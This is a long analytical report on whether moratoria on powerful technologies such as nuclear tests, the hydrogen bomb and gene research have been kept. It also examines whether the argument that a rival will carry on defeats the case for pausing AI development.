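# Have moratoria on powerful technologies been kept, and does the fear of rivals defeat the case for pausing?

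## What a moratorium is, and the argument that a rival will carry on

A moratorium, or pause, is a promise to stop an activity for a time or until some condition is met. Governments have promised to stop nuclear test explosions and to stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for new weapons. Biologists have promised to hold off on certain experiments with genes and viruses. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers and executives have asked for something similar in artificial intelligence, from a full stop to a slower pace. This report asks whether the people who make these promises keep them, and what happens to the side that stops if its rival doesn't.

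The promise can take several forms:

- One state makes a declaration of its own. The United States did this when it gave up testing missiles that fly straight up to destroy satellites.
- Several states make matching declarations. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have each said that they no longer produce material for nuclear warheads.
- States sign a treaty, which binds them in law and often includes some means of checking.
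- A funder stops paying, as the US government did in 2014 for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Laboratories with other money can carry on.
- A profession agrees among its own members to wait, as molecular biologists did over gene splicing in 1974. The main penalty for breaking ranks is the disapproval of colleagues.

Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy examined declared moratoria in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a Singapore research school. A declaration binds a state politically but not legally, and the state can revoke it at any time. Cleobury still thinks declarations have value, because most states treat them much as they would a legal commitment, and a moratorium that has lasted for decades, like the one on nuclear testing, is harder to abandon than a new one. But a declaration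 binds only the state that makes it, and the four countries that gave up producing material for warheads have not persuaded China, India or Pakistan to do the same.

Whether a pause is unilateral or mutual matters more than which of these forms it takes. A party keeps a unilateral pause whatever the others do, and a mutual pause on condition that the others keep it too. The form of the promise doesn't always settle which it is, because a state can make a conditional promise alone. Russia declared its own moratorium on the missiles that a lapsed treaty with the United States had banned, then said it would revoke the moratorium if American missiles of that type went to Europe and Asia.

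### Keeping, checking and breaking the promise

Compliance means refraining from what a moratorium forbids despite having the wish and ability to do it. A country without rockets complies with a ban on anti-satellite tests only in a trivial sense. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) largely accepted other scholars' finding that states mostly keep their treaties, even with little enforcement, but objected that these treaties often ask for little more than states would have done anyway. They judged an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A perfect record of keeping shallow agreements is therefore poor evidence that states would keep a very deep one, such as a promise to stop work on a technology that might decide a war.

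Verification is how parties check on each other, for example by using seismic stations to detect underground explosions. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, a United Nations disarmament institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, says that a good system does not need to catch every violation. A cheat can never be sure of going undetected, or for how long, and that uncertainty is a deterrent. But it does little to stop a government that doesn't mind getting caught. The handbook also says that where a violation would threaten national security, the other parties must detect it early enough to respond. The response window is the time they have to detect the violation and respond, from when a rival begins it until the rival's lead becomes decisive.

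Declared moratoria usually come with no verification. This matters a great deal for warhead material, and Cleobury concedes that outsiders can hardly know whether the countries that promised to stop producing it have stopped. It matters less for nuclear tests, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide.

Breakout means resuming the forbidden activity, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage before others can respond. For example, a state might prepare its test site and devices throughout a testing moratorium, then set off a long series of explosions while its rivals' sites are idle. Breakout is hard to guard against partly because such preparations need not violate any rules.

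Displacement occurs when forbidden work moves to a country, laboratory or funder that the moratorium does not cover, as when a virologist loses a grant at home and runs the same experiment abroad. The work still gets done, even if everyone bound by the moratorium complies.

### The race argument

On 15 September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development, "Because then we will lose our edge to China". The remark appears in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). The reasoning is much older than AI, and American officials used a version of it in favour of the hydrogen bomb. Set out in full, from the point of view of a country deciding whether to pause, it has four premises:

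1. The rival will continue.
2. Our pausing will not change that.
3. The rival getting there first is worse than our getting there first.
4. Continuing is not itself so dangerous that it outweighs this.

If all four claims are true, pausing is a mistake. In that sentence, Johnson assumes the first and asserts something like the third, but leaves out the other two, which much of the dispute is about.

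Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. A rival may well be continuing today because we are, in which case premise 1 is true and premise 2 may be false. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in the lexicon *Coming to Terms with Security*, describe arms races this way: each country adds to its forces in response to what it believes the other is adding. Neither side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, so each takes the other's buildup as a sign of hostile intent. This is a reason to doubt premise 2, but it doesn't refute it, because a rival that builds in response to us might still continue if we stopped. It might do so out of lingering fear, because its laboratories and ministries have their own reasons to continue, or because it sees a chance to get ahead.

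The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this premise in *Against racing to AGI*, a paper on artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field of thought. They argue that a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, and that a country that races may bring about the contest it fears. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what. They call that condition unrealistic, since no state is guaranteed to race. They may be right, but much depends on whether they are, since even these firm opponents of racing don't say that a country should hold back if premises 1 and 2 are both beyond doubt.

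Premise 3 is about the winner's advantage, meaning how much better it is to get a technology first than second. In the AI debate, people often claim that this advantage is extreme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. If the argument is purely self-interested, the rival's identity hardly matters, because any foreign state with that much power would be a threat. But most people who make the argument in public also have the rival's character in mind. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That claim is moral as well as strategic, and it needs the further premise that the world as a whole would be better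 off if our side won.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would settle so much. The advantage may go only to a country several generations of AI ahead of its competitor, and a lead that large is hard to keep because spies can steal a finished model and a frightened rival can sabotage a data centre. If they are right, coming second is bad but survivable, and the argument is much less urgent.

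AI differs most from earlier cases on premise 4. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count two familiar risks of racing, that the rival overtakes you anyway and that the contest leads to war. Their third risk is new, that humans lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are, whereas a hydrogen bomb has no goals of its own. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It holds that superintelligence, meaning here AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work, would threaten everyone no matter who built it or where. If that is right, premise 3 fails along with premise 4, because it would no longer matter much who built it first.

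Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves raise a good objection to this. If the rival will continue regardless, most of the danger exists whatever we do. The comparison is then between the danger that our own continuing adds, which might be small, and a large drop in the chance that the rival wins. So the premises aren't independent. The surer one is of premises 1 and 2, the easier premise 4 is to defend, and doubting that the rival will continue regardless makes premise 4 harder to accept too.

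A country can also slow the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it, which is called pacing and is what Amodei proposes. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) asks how much a country could slow down, weighing the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of losing the lead. The same four premises apply to pacing, but less is at stake on each side because the country falls behind its rivals less than it would by stopping.

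### What changes when the pause is mutual

The race argument is strongest against a unilateral pause. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used it against such a pause after a public statement called for a halt to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute cited a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced shortly after the statement came out.

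A mutual pause removes premise 1, because the rival has promised to stop too. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares the rivalry to a footrace with a huge prize for the winner and a punishment for the loser. Runners who can only win or lose will run as hard as they can, but running is no longer the obvious choice if they can agree to cancel the race.

To turn the race argument against a mutual pause, its supporters have to replace premise 1. They need to show that the rival would break its promise, that the others would not find out within the response window, and that the rival would meanwhile gain a lead large enough to matter. All three are needed, because a rival caught cheating in the first month has gained little before the other side resumes. Critics of a moratorium often stop at the first claim, arguing that the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each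 is tempted to defect even if both would be better off stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* disputes even that, and treats the lack of ways to verify an AI agreement as a separate obstacle. It is right to separate the two, because a strong motive to cheat is much less dangerous when cheating is easy to detect.

The length of the pause also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) grants that a mutual pause spares each government the risk of stopping alone. But the world's computing power would keep growing while the most advanced models stayed the same, so a government that began cheating late in the pause would need less time to match those models than one that began early. Checks that could catch cheating in time during the first year might therefore be too slow by the fifth.

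Opponents can also raise a different objection, that the rival would never sign. That may be true, but it would mean that a mutual pause is unavailable, not that it would be a mistake. In the same remarks to Reuters, Johnson rejected a transnational agency for AI but said he was sure that the American and Chinese presidents needed to "make commitments to one another".

### Five questions to put to each case

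Moratoria differ so much that a bare verdict of "kept" or "broken" hides most of what is interesting about them. The same five questions make them comparable:

1. What did the parties promise?
2. Could anyone check?
3. Who broke the promise?
4. When did others find out?
5. Did anyone argue from a rival, and were they right?

The date a violation is discovered deserves as much attention as the violation itself. A breach found within a week and one found after fifteen years are both failures, but only the first leaves time to respond. On the last question, a correct prediction that a rival will carry on establishes only premise 1, because the rival may have carried on in response to the programme that the prediction helped to justify.

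### Two biases in the record

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technologies nobody built leave few traces. People remember new weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget proposals that governments shelved. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Elsewhere Maas lists about 160 candidates for technologies that people delayed, held back or dropped, many of which still need proper study.

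Hindsight makes the undercount worse. When a state drops a promising weapon, later observers tend to conclude that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. They are sometimes right, but Maas argues that in other cases the cause was political infighting or diplomatic haggling, and in a few it seems to have been real concern about risk, treaty obligations or public opinion.

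The list is good evidence against the idea that states build whatever they can, which bears on premise 1. It is much weaker evidence about moratoria, because most of the entries involve no promise to anyone. Some hardly count as restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody thought of it, and the early electric car, which Maas says lost out because petrol cars seemed more masculine, also had poor batteries. Maas also doesn't claim that the history applies neatly to AI. Past restraint was easier where a technology took years to develop with nothing to sell along the way, or where a single institution controlled it, and neither is true of AI.

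The other bias makes moratoria look better than they were. Violations can stay hidden for years, as the Soviet germ weapons programme did despite a treaty that banned such weapons. A moratorium with no known breach may therefore have been broken in secret, especially if it is recent, because defectors have had less time to talk and archives less time to open. There is no reason to expect this bias to cancel out the first, which concerns technologies that states quietly dropped. How far to trust a clean record depends mostly on whether anyone could have seen a violation. Decades without a detected nuclear test are strong evidence that a country has not set off a large one, but decades without detected production of warhead material are much weaker evidence that it has made none.

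## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, built because a rival might build them

The United States twice built a new kind of nuclear weapon largely because its leaders feared that a rival would build one first. No moratorium covered either weapon, but the two decisions test the race argument, especially its first premise, that the rival will continue. That premise stopped being true for the atomic bomb in 1942, three years before the first bomb was ready, but it was true for the hydrogen bomb from the start.

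### The German bomb that never came

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because chemists in Nazi Germany had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in the winter of 1938–39. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had emigrated to the United States, tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, which was close to a moratorium on publishing. His efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to a study cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Szilard and other émigrés of Jewish descent also pressed for an Allied bomb.

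Fear of a German bomb spread, and Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that it peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, just as their project moved from research to production. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence on German work, but assumed that German physicists were as able as American ones and might have started earlier. His estimate also helped his case for a faster programme.

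German officials reached the opposite conclusion in the winter of 1941–42. After reviewing the army's uranium research, they decided that a bomb could not come in time to affect the war and moved the project to a civilian research council, as the historian Mark Walker relates in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024). The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea of a German bomb a little later, to June 1942, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg voiced scepticism at a meeting called by the armaments minister, Albert Speer.

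Research continued after both dates. The scientists risked losing their exemption from front-line service, so they told officials that such weapons would be immensely powerful and that the Americans were probably working on them. Speer gave them generous support. The argument that a rival might build the bomb thus kept a programme going in Germany too, though it was small and never became an industrial effort to make a bomb.

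Germany's decision was not made out of restraint, although two of its physicists later described their own conduct as restraint. Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker claimed they visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 to try to get physicists on all sides to refuse to build the bomb. Walker, writing for the Deutsches Museum, rejects this story. According to him, Heisenberg told Bohr about Germany's work on atomic bombs in the hope of learning how far the Americans had got.

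The Allies were slow to find out that they had no competitor. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, would not rely on that conclusion. He wrote in January 1944 that reports of German uranium stocks and the early interest of German scientists "must be explained away" first. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was not convinced until the following spring. It had taken the British about eighteen months, and Groves nearly three years, to recognise what Germany had decided by mid-1942.

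His caution is easy to defend while a German bomb might still have fallen on London. But no spy can prove that a secret factory doesn't exist, so hardly anything short of Germany's defeat could have met his standard. When Germany did surrender, the project continued, so the race argument explains why it began but not why it was finished. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had told congressmen in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing that race to them in the past tense. The target was now Japan, and the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb, as Joseph Rotblat told Makhijani decades later.

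Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined to deter a German bomb, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, once the German threat had gone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In the *Rotblat Account*, a memoir written forty years later, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Colleagues who stayed most often told him that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. A rival's scientists could have the same reasons to continue after ours had stopped.

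### The committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for an intensive effort on "the Super", a bomb in which a fission explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more would make the explosion bigger, with no limit except the difficulty of delivering the bomb. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, for advice on the proposal.

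Nobody at the committee's meeting on 29 and 30 October would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Technical doubt was not the main reason. The *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949) gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The members did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and asked for more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and work on "boosting" fission bombs with a little fusion fuel. But the eight present disagreed about what kind of promise the United States should make.

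Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super, in effect a unilateral pause with no end date. They argued mainly against premise 4, that continuing is not too dangerous. They wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", because the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and the fallout from even a few might have global effects. They also rejected premise 3, that it would be much worse for the rival to get there first, arguing that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could answer with its large stock of atomic bombs to comparable effect.

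The majority also hoped that American restraint would set an example, but they offered no good reason to think Stalin would follow it. This was the weakest part of their case, but the rest did not depend on it. If atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet super bomb, the United States could forgo its own whatever Stalin did. The majority annex says that a super bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer later played this down. In 1954 he testified, in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

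Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". Their language was harsher than the majority's, but their proposal was closer to a mutual pause. The president would condemn the weapon and invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. Fermi and Rabi didn't specify what should happen if Moscow refused, but according to the main report, some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Fermi testified at the 1954 hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

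Fermi and Rabi also addressed the problem of cheating. They thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect a test even without inspectors, and they thought American atomic bombs could deter any use of a Super built in secret. The full committee had agreed that nobody could be confident in a design without exploding it. This made verification workable, because a country that cheated could do the theory in secret but could not get a weapon it trusted without a very large and visible explosion. But the instruments were new. The historian David Holloway notes in Physics Today (1996) that the detection system was ready only just in time for the Soviet test of August 1949, which might otherwise have remained secret.

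### "Can the Russians do it?"

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", according to *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, the memorandum its chairman sent to President Truman (Lilienthal, 1949). Even the two dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, proposed first approaching Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, then developing the bomb if that failed.

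Strauss took a harder line in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (25 November 1949), recommending that the United States develop the hydrogen bomb at the highest priority. He argued that a Soviet programme might have started years earlier and be close to completion, and that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds. He also argued that the Kremlin wouldn't believe a public renunciation, and that reversing one later might look like a sign of hostile intent. This last objection applies to any unilateral pause, since resuming work in a crisis can be more provocative than never having stopped.

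Teller, who had promoted the hydrogen bomb for years, warned that the United States might fall dangerously behind. According to the physicist Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the bomb's advocates generally believed that the Soviets would build one sooner or later. They thought abstaining would make the United States a second-class power at best and would amount to surrender at worst.

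The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) gave the most complete official statement of the race argument in a memorandum of 23 November. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon (premise 3). They also claimed that a unilateral American decision to abstain would not prevent development elsewhere (premises 1 and 2), and that the military considerations "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objection (premise 4). They cited no evidence that a Soviet programme existed, only information that the weapon might be within Soviet means. They did not discuss a mutual pledge, so they did not answer Fermi and Rabi.

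Truman found the chiefs persuasive. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the decision in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman had asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson for advice. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes, they recommended going ahead. According to a second-hand account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice".

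That question covered only whether the Soviets could build the bomb, not whether they were building it or whether anything the United States did could stop them. Acheson's advisers had considered the first point and agreed that the government must assume the Soviets were going ahead. Truman announced the same day that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

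### The attempt to postpone the first test

In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. Oppenheimer then gave up his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably make such a bomb, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The government scheduled a full test for 1 November 1952.

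Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, saw that date as a deadline. He argued that the last chance to prevent hydrogen bombs would be gone once a true one had exploded. Bush sat on a State Department panel on disarmament whose members chose Oppenheimer as chairman. They also decided to seek Bundy as their secretary, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952), so his essay is not a detached account. Bush suggested offering the Soviets a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. The Soviets had always refused inspections, but as the Substack writer johnw explains in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, the explosions would be large enough to detect without them.

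This was a smaller restriction on the United States than the committee's majority had proposed in 1949, since laboratories could continue their theoretical work. But the test device weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon, and officials expected to need roughly another eighteen months to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. Each month of postponement could delay those weapons by a month, while the state of the Soviet programme remained unknown.

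Bush took the idea to Acheson, who would not try to change a plan with so much technical and political momentum. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. He did hear an unrelated suggestion to wait until after the November election, but thought that waiting would let politics affect national security. The test went ahead on schedule.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

Truman's advisers were right about the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, its most famous physicist, began hydrogen bomb research in 1948, well before Truman's decision. He later said he had regarded himself as "a soldier in this new scientific war", as quoted by Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Bundy found no evidence that the Soviet leadership ever hesitated. According to York, both countries had studied the weapon earlier but began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950.

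So premise 1 was true, and the Soviets did not need Truman's announcement to start work on a hydrogen bomb. Premise 2 is harder to judge. Sakharov and his colleagues believed their work was necessary to achieve "a balance in the world", so they were responding to American power in general, even if not to the American hydrogen bomb programme. If the United States had given up the hydrogen bomb, its atomic stockpile would still have given them much of their motive.

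The main tests went as follows:

| Date | Test | Yield | Kind of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | US, "Mike" | 10 megatons | Teller–Ulam design, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | US, "King" | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| August 1953 | Soviet, "layer cake" | 400 kilotons | Mostly fission, with some fusion fuel |
| March 1954 | US, "Bravo" | 15 megatons | Teller–Ulam design, easily adapted for aircraft |
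| November 1955 | Soviet | 1.6 megatons | Design similar to Teller–Ulam |

York, writing before a precise figure was public, put the last yield at "a few megatons".

The Soviet Union tested its counterpart to Mike three years after the United States tested Mike, as *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) pointed out. The race looks much closer if Mike is compared with the first Soviet test to use fusion, which came only about nine months later, and Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time. But that 1953 device could not produce an explosion of almost any size, as the Teller–Ulam design used in Mike could, and its yield was below that of King, an American bomb with no fusion fuel.

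American testing may even have helped the Soviets catch up. York thought that the Mike test showed them that a much better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues to how the design worked. Another article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the debris may well have revealed the essential secret, strong compression of the fusion fuel. British scientists did learn this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. It is unproven that Soviet scientists learned it from Mike's debris, but if they did, the test shortened the American lead.

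Sakharov gave the advocates of the hydrogen bomb their best evidence. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as later writing that Soviet leaders would have taken any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as "a clever feint" or as stupidity. Either way, he wrote, they would have avoided the trap and exploited the mistake. His account is more credible because he was judging his own government and by then had every reason to want the arms race to have been avoidable. Still, he was a young physicist when Truman decided, and he had no part in Stalin's deliberations. His remark is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example, but weaker evidence against a test ban, which would have relied on instruments to catch a violation, not on Soviet goodwill.

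### Whether waiting would have cost the American lead

York considered what would have happened if the United States had abstained and the Soviet Union had not. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they actually did, even without the Mike test to learn from. The Americans would have detected the Soviet test of August 1953, recognised that it used fusion, and begun a crash programme. The actual American programme took nearly three years from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At that pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have led to a test in April 1956, about five months after the Soviet one. York thought the Americans would probably have been quicker, because they would have had better computers, wider support and results from boosted fission bombs.

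A lag that long would have mattered little. York reckoned that it usually takes several years to go from a first test to a large number of finished weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. It would also have had many more atomic bombs, including half-megaton ones like King. York thought the Soviets would most likely have made their breakthrough only in 1957 or 1958, after a large American test had shown them that it was possible.

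York, who later worked for a nuclear test ban in the Carter administration, made some generous assumptions in his calculation. He assumed that American scientists would have found Teller and Ulam's idea about as quickly under a programme that started three years later. But the timing of inventions is hard to predict, and Teller and Ulam had their idea while working on an experiment that was part of the American response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Even so, his result would have to be wrong by years before the Soviet lead became decisive, because the American atomic stockpile would have protected the country while it caught up.

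Bundy accepted York's technical case but still thought Truman had chosen correctly between the two options put to him. He argued that no president could have avoided severe political damage if the United States had abstained alone and the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough. He objected that nobody gave Truman a third option, a ban on hydrogen bomb tests like the one Fermi and Rabi had implied. He blamed this omission on secrecy, narrow staff work and the bitterness between the two camps. He also pointed to the failure of the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which had left several of the people involved wary of proposing anything weaker.

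Bundy slightly overstated how little Truman was told. The commission's memorandum reported, in one sentence near the end of its main text, that two advisers wanted the United States to abstain only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same. Elsewhere it said the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test. Truman therefore had the main elements of the proposal, but nobody put them together or argued for them.

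Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and Sakharov's testimony suggests that he wouldn't have. But the United States would have lost little by making the offer in early 1950, because the first American test was more than two and a half years away and theoretical work could have continued during negotiations.

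## Nuclear test moratoria from 1958 to 2026

Vannevar Bush's idea of halting the arms race by stopping nuclear tests was first tried in 1958, six years after officials shelved it. By then, fallout from the Bravo test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and opposition to testing had become a mass movement. The 1958 halt was the first of three by one or more of the main nuclear powers. It lasted almost three years and ended with a Soviet test series that included the largest explosion ever set off. In the second, the Soviet Union alone stopped testing for nineteen months. The third grew out of national declarations in the early 1990s and was still in place in December 2026, though under strain.

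### Three promises with different terms, 1958–1961

The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt, on 31 March 1958, having just finished a large series of tests. It reserved the right to resume if the West continued. The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they had planned for that summer. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union also refrained. Britain made a similar offer. All three countries then tested as much as they could before that date. The last American explosion came on 30 October, but the Soviet Union set off two more on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower said these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being.

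The three governments signed no agreement, and their promises soon differed. In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension to the end of the year, Britain said it would not test while the talks were useful, and the Soviet Union pledged not to resume unless the Western powers did. On 29 December Eisenhower declared that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet pledge not to resume testing first remained in place.

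Small underground tests were harder to detect than large atmospheric ones. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could identify explosions down to about five kilotons. New American data soon suggested that this estimate was too optimistic. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb set off inside a large enough cavity would produce a seismic signal hundreds of times weaker than one packed tightly in rock. This technique, called decoupling, is central to the American accusations against China in 2026.

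Negotiators came close to a deal in the spring of 1960. The Soviet Union accepted the idea of a treaty covering only the tests that instruments could identify, with a moratorium on smaller tests. In May a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit that might have settled the remaining points collapsed.

Meanwhile, American scientists were secretly running very small nuclear experiments. In a "hydronuclear" experiment, conventional explosives compress a bomb core from which the designers have removed much of the fissile material, so that a chain reaction barely starts before the core flies apart. Los Alamos carried out 35 between January 1960 and August 1961, and the largest released less nuclear energy than half a pound of TNT. Their main purpose was to find out whether a warhead could produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off its explosives at one point.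 Eisenhower approved them on the understanding that they were not weapons tests.

The experiments broke no American promise, because almost none remained in force by 1960, and they were of little use for designing new weapons. But they would violate the present test ban treaty as most of its signatories read it. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) explains that such experiments release nuclear energy and that the treaty allows no such release. The United States now accuses Russia and China of conducting tests that break the same rule.

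France had not joined the moratorium and saw no reason to accept a halt agreed by three countries that already had the bomb. It tested its first bomb, with a yield of about 70 kilotons, in the Sahara on 13 February 1960, and three more by April 1961. Moscow objected that a NATO member was testing while the Soviet Union was not.

### The Soviet resumption and what it gained

On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. Soviet scientists carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including one on 30 October of 50 megatons, more than three times the yield of Bravo.

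The Soviet Union broke a political promise by resuming tests, but it broke no treaty, and no rule had forbidden it to prepare for them. It had pledged not to test as long as the Western powers didn't, and neither the United States nor Britain had resumed. Its announcement cited the French tests, which is a weak excuse because Moscow had held off for eighteen months after France's first explosion. It evidently hadn't regarded French testing as a release from its pledge until it wanted to resume.

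Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev told the scientists on 10 July that tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing that this would favour the United States and endanger the test ban talks, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the group. The first test came only seven and a half weeks after that meeting. The weapons laboratories had never stopped designing, so they had almost three years of ideas to test.

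Moscow had announced the breach, so discovering it required no instruments. The American programme was less ready to resume testing than the Soviet one. The United States carried out a small underground test in Nevada within two weeks, on 15 September, but did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962. In March 1962 President Kennedy judged that the Soviet series had brought real gains but had not by itself given Moscow superiority, and that another series might be more serious if the United States did not respond. By that account, breaking the moratorium worked in that the Soviet Union completed a long series before its rival could match it, but the lead never became decisive.

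The damage to later moratoria was greater. Kennedy resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". More than twenty years later, many of Reagan's officials still remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again", the American ambassador Jack Matlock wrote in a memoir (cited in Bidgood and Revill, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, 2026).

### The partial ban of 1963

Countries set off 178 nuclear explosions in 1962, more than in any other year. The Cuban missile crisis that October gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to look for an agreement, but talks on a complete ban had stalled over inspections. The United States wanted about seven a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

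In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from outside its territory, so it needed no inspectors. None of its three original parties has since set off a nuclear bomb in those places, although some American and Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the treaty also forbids.

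The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The signatories tested underground at a rapid pace for almost three more decades. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the laboratories stayed busy and the country stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly. The United States had not made such preparations during the first moratorium, so it was not ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly when the Soviet Union began testing again in 1961.

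### Gorbachev's unilateral moratorium, 1985–1987

Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985, three months after taking office, to propose that both countries stop testing. On 28 July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop alone from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, but he renewed the moratorium several times. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the nineteen months in which the Soviet Union carried out none. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test that month.

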